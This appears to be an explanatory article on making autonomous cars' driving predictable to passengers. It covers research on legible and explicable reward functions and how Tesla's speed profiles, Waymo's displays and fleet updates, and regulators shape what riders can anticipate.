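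Legibility and predictability can conflict. A robot that reaches straight for one of two neighbouring objects moves predictably, but an observer can't tell at first which object it will take. If its hand swings wide of the other object, the observer can tell sooner, but the path is less predictable. Similarly, a car that drifts towards the edge of its lane well before changing lanes makes the manoeuvre more legible, but a passenger who already knows about the lane change may find the drift odd.

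A legible reward model reveals priorities that apply to many drives, while legible motion reveals the goal of one movement. A car could make every lane change obvious in advance and still leave its passenger guessing which gaps it will accept. The ideas are nevertheless connected, as the mathematics shows. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, score the predictability of a trajectory as

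predictability(ξ) = exp(−C(ξ))

where C is the cost function that the observer expects the robot to follow. A car's own cost function may be different. If its reward model is legible, passengers can bring their idea of C closer to the real one, and the car's motion becomes more predictable to them without changing at all.

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people to watch videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot or a human reaching for one of two objects. People who saw the legible motion identified the goal sooner and more accurately. They scored 6.75 on average, compared with 5.73 for the predictable motion and about 2.5 for guessing. Other participants rated the predictable motion as closer to what they had expected, by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. Both effects were small, and for the two-armed robot, participants found the motion meant to be predictable no more expected than the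 legible one.

To find out why, the researchers asked five more people how they thought this robot would reach for the object. Each described a different path. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, while another expected it to move one joint at a time. No single cost function would have matched all their expectations. Passengers probably have more similar expectations of a car, since they know how people drive, but the experiment is a reason not to assume that they all expect the same thing.

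Dragan and Srinivasa also mention preliminary evidence that people can get used to a robot's cost function by watching the robot, but with severe limitations, especially when the cost function was less natural. If the same is true of cars, the choice of reward function affects how much passengers can learn, however good the examples are.

### Features that passengers can notice and name

Passengers can use a car's reward function only if they notice the features it depends on. They can feel hard braking and see a small gap, but they can't see the car's estimate of how likely a pedestrian is to step into the road. The reward function also needs to have few features, because the number of possible trade-offs grows quickly. Five features can conflict in 10 pairs, and ten features in 45.

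Designers can write a short list of features that everyone understands, but it may leave out something that matters. Katz, Maleki and colleagues measured the effect of such omissions in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*. They started with four hand-written features for highway driving: staying in the lane, keeping up speed, facing the right way and avoiding collisions. They then added a fifth, which a small neural network learned from each person's choices.

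Fifteen licensed drivers compared 100 pairs of drives used to train the program and another 75 used to test it. Adding the learned feature improved the program's predictions for 14 of the 15 drivers, by between 2% and 21%. The improvement was small for people whose choices the hand-written features already predicted well, and the one person for whom predictions did not improve was the one they had predicted best. A fully readable reward function is therefore almost as accurate for some people but much less accurate for others.

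Without the learned feature, the best drives were nearly identical for almost everyone, so the car could hardly have reflected personal styles. Adding the feature made the drives vary from person to person, and the car stayed on the road and avoided collisions for everyone except the person whose accuracy had not improved.

The learned feature is hard for a passenger to understand because it has no name. Katz and colleagues plotted one person's feature and found that it favoured driving straight, staying on the road, keeping clear of the other car and being to its left. They interpreted the preference for the left as a wish to keep up with traffic. The network could not initially distinguish a car ahead from one behind. When they added an input that let it do so, they found that this person preferred to be in front.

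The learned feature can also make the readable weights misleading. For some people it favoured turning right, and a large weight on the hand-written feature for facing the correct way cancelled this out. A passenger who saw that weight might conclude that the reward function put unusual emphasis on driving straight, when the weight was mostly offsetting the learned feature. A company could use this kind of learning to find out what its list of features lacks, and then try to write a new feature that people can name.

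### Weights that change with the situation

A passenger who has learned a car's weights can apply them in new situations only if the weights stay the same or change according to a rule the passenger knows. Rosbach's network doesn't meet this condition because it chooses new weights for each situation. But fixed weights would be a poor choice for a car that should leave more room on a wet road.

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, propose keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the features instead. In their example, a robot arm can pass over a cold stove but should keep its distance from a hot one. The person's concern for safety is the same in both cases, but distance from the stove matters more when it is hot. A calibrated feature takes the ordinary feature and the situation as inputs and produces an adjusted value:

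R(s) = θ · φ′(φ(s), s)

Here s is the current situation, φ(s) is the list of ordinary feature values, φ′ adjusts them, and θ is the list of weights.

Suppose the car in the merging example doubles its closeness values in the rain. With c = 4, merging ahead in the original scene now scores −5.8 and merging behind scores −4.8, so the car merges behind, although it would merge ahead on a dry road. A passenger who knows how the car drives in dry weather only has to learn this one extra rule. Without such a rule, they would have to learn a new trade-off for each kind of weather.

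To learn the adjustments, the program shows a person two situations and asks which one better respects a single feature, such as distance from the stove. In simulated tests, once the method had learned the adjustments, it needed about a tenth as many comparisons as existing methods to learn a new reward function equally accurately. With only five to ten comparisons, it was up to 15% more accurate. Here, a more readable structure also made learning more efficient, although it requires ordinary features that people can interpret. The method sometimes failed to learn that a feature should stop mattering, for instance when the stove was off.

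Twelve people also taught the program how the sharpness of a utensil and the heat of a stove should affect a robot arm's distance from people and from the stove. They rated all the calibrated features as closer to their preferences than the uncalibrated ones. The ratings improved between 25 and 50 answers but changed little between 50 and 100.

The participants' preferences varied considerably. For distance from a person, six of the twelve wanted roughly the same rule, and the other six wanted five different variations of it. Passengers may also disagree about how much more room a car should leave in the rain. They can't be expected to guess the car's rule, so the car would have to tell them. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues asked people to judge rules that those same people had taught the robot, so the experiment doesn't show whether a newcomer could use such a rule to predict what the robot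 will do.

### Reward functions shaped like trees

A decision tree replaces the weighted sum with a series of yes-or-no questions. Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, use trees in which each question checks whether one measurement reaches a threshold. The answers lead to a fixed reward for that moment, and the score of a trajectory is the total over all its moments. An invented tree for merging could work like this:

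- If the gap to another car is less than 1 second, the reward is −6 per second.
- If the gap is larger but the car is below its preferred speed, the reward is −1 per second.
- Otherwise, the reward is 0.

Merging ahead scores −6 if the car spends 1 second in a small gap. Merging behind scores −4 if the car has to drive slowly for 4 seconds, so it merges behind. If it had to drive slowly for 8 seconds, it would merge ahead. The rules are easy to read, but the passenger still has to estimate how long each situation will last.

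The program learns a tree from people's choices between pairs of trajectories. It estimates a score for each trajectory, then repeatedly adds to the tree the question that best explains the differences between the scores, until the tree reaches a maximum size. The choices don't show which moments a person liked or disliked, so the program starts by treating every moment as contributing equally to the score. Bewley and Lecue report that the method learned suitable rewards from relatively little feedback in four standard test problems, with some failures.

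The invented tree is so simple that it scores a gap of 0.9 seconds no better than one of 0.1 seconds, so a car that has to squeeze in has no reason to leave the larger gap. Adding questions would fix this but make the tree harder to remember. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* reports that programs trained with a more flexible kind of tree often perform about as well as those trained with larger neural networks, though they may do worse on some tasks.

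These researchers also used trees to find where a learned reward function did not match what people intended, and Bewley and Lecue also used theirs for debugging. This work is good evidence that an engineer can inspect a tree, but it doesn't show that a passenger could use one to anticipate a merge.

### When the car doesn't follow its reward function

Even a simple reward function is useless for prediction if something else decides what the car does. Suppose the car with c = 4 also has a safety rule that forbids merging whenever closeness would exceed 0.5. In the original scene, merging ahead earns the higher reward, but the rule forces the car to merge behind. A passenger who doesn't know the rule will predict wrongly, and may then conclude that c is above 6 and mispredict other merges too. Knowing the rule prevents both mistakes, so safety rules don't have to make a car harder to predict.

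Fallback systems, which take over when the main driving system fails or the car enters conditions it was not designed for, are harder to anticipate. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) describes several types. Some stop the car immediately, and others let it continue with restrictions, for example by slowing down or pulling onto the shoulder. A car with full backup systems can carry on as normal, and its passengers may not notice anything.

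The planned fallback may also be impossible when it is needed. A car designed to pull over can't do so if another vehicle is blocking the shoulder. Shinde and colleagues propose rating a car's fallback ability both as designed and as tested in particular conditions, to show any gap between the two. They also propose measuring how well people outside an automated vehicle, such as pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers, can predict what it will do, but not how well its passengers can.

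If an end-to-end network has no explicit reward function, engineers could fit one to its recorded drives. They would then have to check that it predicts the network's driving in scenes they did not fit it to. Habibian and colleagues point out that watching a robot many times shows only parts of what it has learned. A company that describes such a car as "defensive" should therefore check that description against the car's driving in many different situations, including rare ones.

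### Changing the car to fit expectations

Instead of helping passengers understand the car, designers can make the car do what passengers already expect. Gong and Zhang, in *Explicable Policy Search*, train a program to maximize

own reward + λ × explicability

Explicability is highest when the program's behaviour matches what the person expects, and λ sets how much explicability counts. The method learns these expectations from people who watch pairs of clips and say which one they expected more, rather than which one they prefer.

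Expectations can be wrong even when people understand the car's priorities. In the driving experiment, a car followed another that suddenly slowed on a sleety road. Of 14 participants, 12 expected braking to slow the car effectively, as it would on a dry road. They also rated distance to the car in front as the most important of four factors in how an automated car should drive. A passenger could know how heavily the car weights distance and still mispredict what it will do, because they misjudge how well the brakes will work.

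The researchers trained three cars for this situation. One followed only its own reward function and changed lanes immediately. Another followed only what people expected, so it braked in its lane and came dangerously close to the car in front. The car trained with explicable policy search braked first and then changed lanes. Eleven new participants, who knew about the sleet, rated all three from 1 to 10:

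| Car | What it did | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | Changed lanes immediately | 5.0 |
| Expectations only | Braked in its lane | 5.9 |
| Explicable policy search | Braked, then changed lanes | 7.6 |

The differences among the three were significant overall (p = .037), but the test treated all 33 ratings as independent, although each person gave three. It also doesn't show which cars differed. A simple comparison of the compromise with braking alone, using the published averages and again treating the ratings as independent, gives p = .10. Participants rated finished drives rather than predicting them, so the result is about what people like to see.

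Gong and Zhang compared explicable policy search with a program that followed only its own reward, using four navigation tasks with simulated people. In three tasks, explicable policy search scored between 1 and 2 points lower, on scores of 93 to 97. In the fourth it scored 2 points higher, which should not happen with perfect training and suggests that differences of this size are partly noise.

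That task also shows how the method handles a dangerous expectation. The simulated people thought the robot would slip on ice and drive easily over sand, but it could handle ice and got stuck in sand. The program took the icy route even though this would surprise people. However, Gong and Zhang chose λ by hand, and a larger value would give more weight to such mistaken expectations.

A car that adapts to expectations can also prevent passengers from learning its real priorities. Suppose a car has c = 4, its passenger believes that c is 10, and the car gets 1.5 extra points for doing what the passenger expects. In the original merging scene, the car merges behind because it loses 1 point by doing so but gains 1.5. The passenger expected this, so they still believe that c is 10. In slightly heavier traffic, where merging behind takes 5 seconds instead of 4, they again expect the car to merge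 behind. But the car would now lose 2 points by doing so, which is more than the bonus, so it merges ahead.

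## What do the style settings and displays of current cars tell passengers?

Drivers change the style of a current car by picking a name from a menu instead of setting weights. Tesla offers such a menu in Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes and changes lanes while a person watches the road. That person remains responsible for the driving and can take over at any time, but for most of a trip is in much the same position as a passenger.

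### Tesla's speed profiles

The owner's manual for the Model S, in the chapter Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, defines five speed profiles, with Sloth as the default:

| Profile | Speed | Lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Sloth | Under the speed limit | Not described |
| Chill | No figure | Slower lanes, minimal lane changes |
| Standard | Normal, adjusted to the flow of traffic | Not described |
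| Hurry | Faster | More frequent lane changes |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry | More frequent lane changes |

Passengers can make some predictions from the order of the profiles. For example, someone who switches from Chill to Hurry should expect the car to change lanes more often. But only Sloth has a speed cap that a driver could check against the speedometer, and its speed can still vary slightly because it drives "at or below" the speed limit, according to Tesla's Model 3 manual.

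The definitions leave out most of the trade-offs that earlier sections describe. They don't mention the gaps the car leaves or how hard it brakes. In the merging example, a driver using Sloth might reasonably guess that the car will merge behind, but would be guessing from the name, because the definition covers only speed.

The car's speed depends on the profile, posted limits, navigation data, surrounding traffic and past data from other Teslas, so the same profile can produce different speeds on the same road. The driver can see the traffic but not the data from other cars.

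Tesla has repeatedly changed what the profiles control. The first version, in 2021, offered Chill, Average and Assertive, which affected following distance and acceleration, according to Not Tesla App's *Tesla introducing Autopilot driving styles with FSD Profiles*. In April 2025, Tesla's manual listed Chill, Standard and Hurry, and drivers separately set how far above the speed limit the car could go, as a percentage. According to later release notes, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.4.5*, the maximum speed depends on the profile, and the scroll button on the steering wheel now selects a profile instead of an exact margin. Drivers with this version can no longer work out the car's maximum speed from a percentage they set, so they have to learn from driving how fast it will go in Hurry.

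A profile can also behave differently after an update, even if its name stays the same. One writer for the Tesla news site Teslarati had the impression that neighbouring profiles differed considerably in version 14.2.1, and that switching from Mad Max to Hurry made the car brake abruptly. Tesla then announced changes to how every profile handles speed in version 15, which reached its first customers in November 2026. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) reports that the new version also monitors the driver's attention less strictly in the faster profiles. A driver who looks away more often has less chance to see a manoeuvre coming.

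The available driving profiles vary by market. In Australia, The Driven tested an update in June 2026 that offered four, from Sloth to Hurry.

Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026) suggests that starting in Sloth lets new users build confidence before they try faster profiles. That seems plausible for comfort, but starting in Sloth has a weakness as a way to teach people what the car does, because someone who has spent a month in Sloth has seen no examples of Hurry. In the 2017 experiments, people who had seen only one of the car's strategies tended to expect it every time.

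Tesla's manual contains no evidence that drivers predict the car better when they know its profile. The company's main claims for version 15 are about safety, including "25x better handling of safety critical cases", and it has not explained what it compared to get that figure. To test whether the profile names help people predict the car, Tesla could show two groups the same drives, tell only one group which profile the car was in, and compare how well they predict what the car will do in new scenes.

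### What a robotaxi rider can choose

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver, so the rider's controls mostly concern the cabin and the trip. Waymo's *In-car features* explains how to start the ride, choose music, set the temperature, call support and ask the car to pull over. None of these controls changes how much room the car leaves when it merges.

Riders can also talk to Gemini, Google's AI assistant, in Waymo's cars. According to Android Authority, Gemini can answer questions about the neighbourhood and take a request to pull over, but it can't control the car's movement or route and has no access to real-time driving data. It could presumably give only a general answer if a rider asked why the car had just braked.

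### What the screens show

Waymo's passenger screen shows the car's route in teal, other vehicles as flat blue rectangles and pedestrians under white spotlights, according to Google Design's *Trusting driverless cars*. The screen can also show text at moments that might puzzle a rider, such as "yielding to pedestrians" when the car stops for longer than usual (Waymo, 2019).

Tesla's screen has traditionally shown computer graphics of the road and the objects the car has detected. According to the manual, the screen highlights the objects the car is responding to and shows blue arrows in the lane when the car slows for traffic ahead. On highways, the driver gets a message about actions such as lane changes.

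Version 15 replaces the graphics with Reality View, a realistic generated video of the car's surroundings from above. Arrows show the car's planned turns, and pins show its planned parking spots. In the announcement reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla promises that drivers can "see & control what FSD is planning to do". Drivers control the car's plan by tapping a point on the screen to send the car there. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, considers this most useful for choosing a parking space or drop-off point. One early owner reported that choosing a spot worked only after turning FSD off, and two others said that their cars had tried to park in a disabled bay.

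An arrow or a pin shows only the next manoeuvre, like the voice and vibration cues in the motion-sickness experiments. A driver can't tell from it whether the car would have turned in front of a faster or closer vehicle. The message "Yielding to pedestrians" also gives the reason for a stop, but not how close a pedestrian has to be before the car gives way.

The drawings of other road users could do more to help passengers learn a car's driving style. If the screen highlights the vehicle alongside when the car brakes for it, passengers can see why the car braked and learn something about its trade-offs. They might also understand why the car brakes on a road that looks empty if the screen shows the obstacle that the car has wrongly detected.

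How much passengers can learn from the screen depends on whether it shows what influenced the car. Tesla warns in its manual that the display may not include everything the car takes into account. The company says that the network that drives the car also produces the Reality View video, but the video could still leave out whatever made the car brake. A realistic video may also seem more complete than a simple drawing.

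An earlier version of Waymo's display showed nearby traffic as laser points. The points fell only on the sides of vehicles that faced the car, so the vehicles looked half-finished, and the designers worried that riders would doubt how well the car perceived its surroundings. The blue rectangles avoid that false impression. But they look the same whether the car has a clear view of a vehicle or has barely detected it, so they don't show riders how certain the car is.

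Sometimes a car doesn't do what it has signalled. Michigan Public (2024) describes a ride in San Francisco in which a Waymo signalled a left turn at an intersection and then didn't make it. The passenger, Dan Avedikian, admitted that he often did the same but had expected better of a robot.

Waymo explains why its status messages should reassure riders, but it does not report comparing riders who saw the messages with riders who didn't. Its account therefore can't show whether the messages made riders less anxious or helped them predict what the car would do. Riders in the newer Ojai vehicles may not be looking at the screens. Just Auto reports that Waymo designed the three screens in these vehicles for a "lean-back" ride, with music and cabin controls within easy reach.

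### When the whole fleet changes its style

For years Waymo's cars were known for extreme politeness. If one reached a stop sign at the same time as another car, it waited. In 2025 people in San Francisco began to notice a change. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) reported that the cars had started to roll forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had nearly finished crossing.

The change was deliberate, according to Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo. He told Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary for expanding the service in a city as busy as San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. When a delivery truck blocks the lane, he said, Waymo's cars now cross the double yellow line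 to get around it, as a human driver would.

Bindley also spoke to people who had learned the cars' old driving style. Jennifer Jeffries, who had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos since May 2024, used to avoid taking them downtown because they weren't agile enough, and once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car. She now takes them there happily, though she sometimes thinks the car has passed very close to something. Marc Schreiber was crossing the street in front of a Waymo and was surprised when it began to accelerate as soon as he had cleared it. He concluded, correctly, that the company had changed the programming.

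Riders were still being surprised the following year. A Los Angeles Times columnist was in a Waymo in Venice Beach at rush hour when it nudged into bumper-to-bumper traffic to turn left. She had read about the reprogramming but evidently didn't expect that manoeuvre.

Waymo has argued that assertive cars blend in and are more predictable, according to WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*. This is probably true for people who expect a robotaxi to drive like a human, but a regular rider who has learned to expect a polite car will find a more assertive one less predictable, at least for a while.

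If an update in the merging example lowers the fleet's c from 10 to 4, the car merges ahead instead of behind in the original scene. But a rider could take several trips without seeing any difference, because the car drives differently only where the flip point lies between 4 and 10.

Experience from before an update can make a rider slower to adjust to it. Suppose the gradual observer from the section on choosing examples, with λ = 1, is deciding between c = 10 and c = 4. Each merge behind in the original scene loses 1 point under c = 4, so it multiplies the odds in favour of c = 10 by e, or about 2.7. Each merge ahead loses 2 points under c = 10, so it divides those odds by e², or about 7.4. A new rider who starts with even odds is 88% sure of c = 4 after a single merge ahead. A regular rider who saw 20 merges behind before the update needs 10 merges ahead to get back to even odds.

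This assumes that the regular gives old and new rides equal weight. Someone who knows that the software has changed can discount the old rides, and one surprise was enough to make Schreiber suspect a change. The example also assumes that Waymo changed a single trade-off everywhere. The company may instead have taught its cars particular manoeuvres, such as passing a stopped truck. A rider who then concludes that the cars are bolder in general could be wrong in other situations. In Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026), readers who wrote in still described cars that froze or overreacted to minor obstacles.

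Waymo also uses updates to correct faults. In November 2026 it recalled its robotaxis over problems with closed freeway lanes and intersections where people direct traffic by hand. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the company fixed the problems with new software. Two days before the recall, Waymo had suspended freeway trips nationwide after California banned its robotaxis from the state's freeways, so riders could no longer use what they had learned about how the cars drove there.

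### What regulators have asked

In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) contacted Tesla about its Mad Max driving mode after social media reports that cars in this mode could exceed the speed limit. The agency stressed that the person behind the wheel was fully responsible for the driving (Shepardson, 2025).

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a formal letter sent to Tesla that December, belongs to an investigation of cars that ran red lights or entered opposing lanes with FSD switched on, for which the agency had received 62 complaints. The letter doesn't mention Mad Max or any other profile, but the investigators also want to know whether the system shows the driver what it is about to do, accurately and early enough for the driver to step in. For each incident involving a crash, they ask for a timeline that starts 30 seconds before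 the first traffic violation and includes both the manoeuvre the car planned and how the system indicated it. Comparing the two would show whether the driver had a fair chance of predicting that manoeuvre.

European regulators have concentrated on speed. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's system in April 2026, and significant updates to the European version must go through RDW first, according to The Star's *Dutch regulator to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software* (2026). That version still let drivers set a margin of up to 50% above the speed limit. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, questioned the margin in June. Tesla justified it by saying that the car sometimes misreads the limit, and that driving exactly at the limit could disrupt traffic when everyone else is going faster. Traficom pointed out that the margin also lets drivers speed deliberately.

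In November RDW approved a changed version under a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving. The largest margin a driver can set fell from 50% to 10%, and the margin now returns to zero each time the car starts (Playtech, *Tesla renunță la posibilitatea de a seta viteze cu 50% peste limită*, 2026). On a road with a limit of 100 km/h, the highest speed a driver can allow has dropped from 150 to 110 km/h. The release notes don't mention the return to zero (Lautier, *Tesla : fini le pilote automatique à 150 km/h*). An owner who set a margin yesterday could find the car driving more slowly today and not know why. The rules may change again, because Sweden wants no margin at all and EU countries have yet to vote on the system.

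Traficom also says that the system sometimes reacts faster than a human can, so the driver has to anticipate situations in which it will make a mistake. In its manual, Tesla tells drivers never to "make assumptions and predict" where the car will stop or continue through an intersection, and warns that the car's behaviour may appear inconsistent. A driver can meet both demands by preparing for mistakes without relying on the car to do the right thing. But the driver can't tell from a speed profile or an arrow showing the planned turn where the car is likely to make mistakes.
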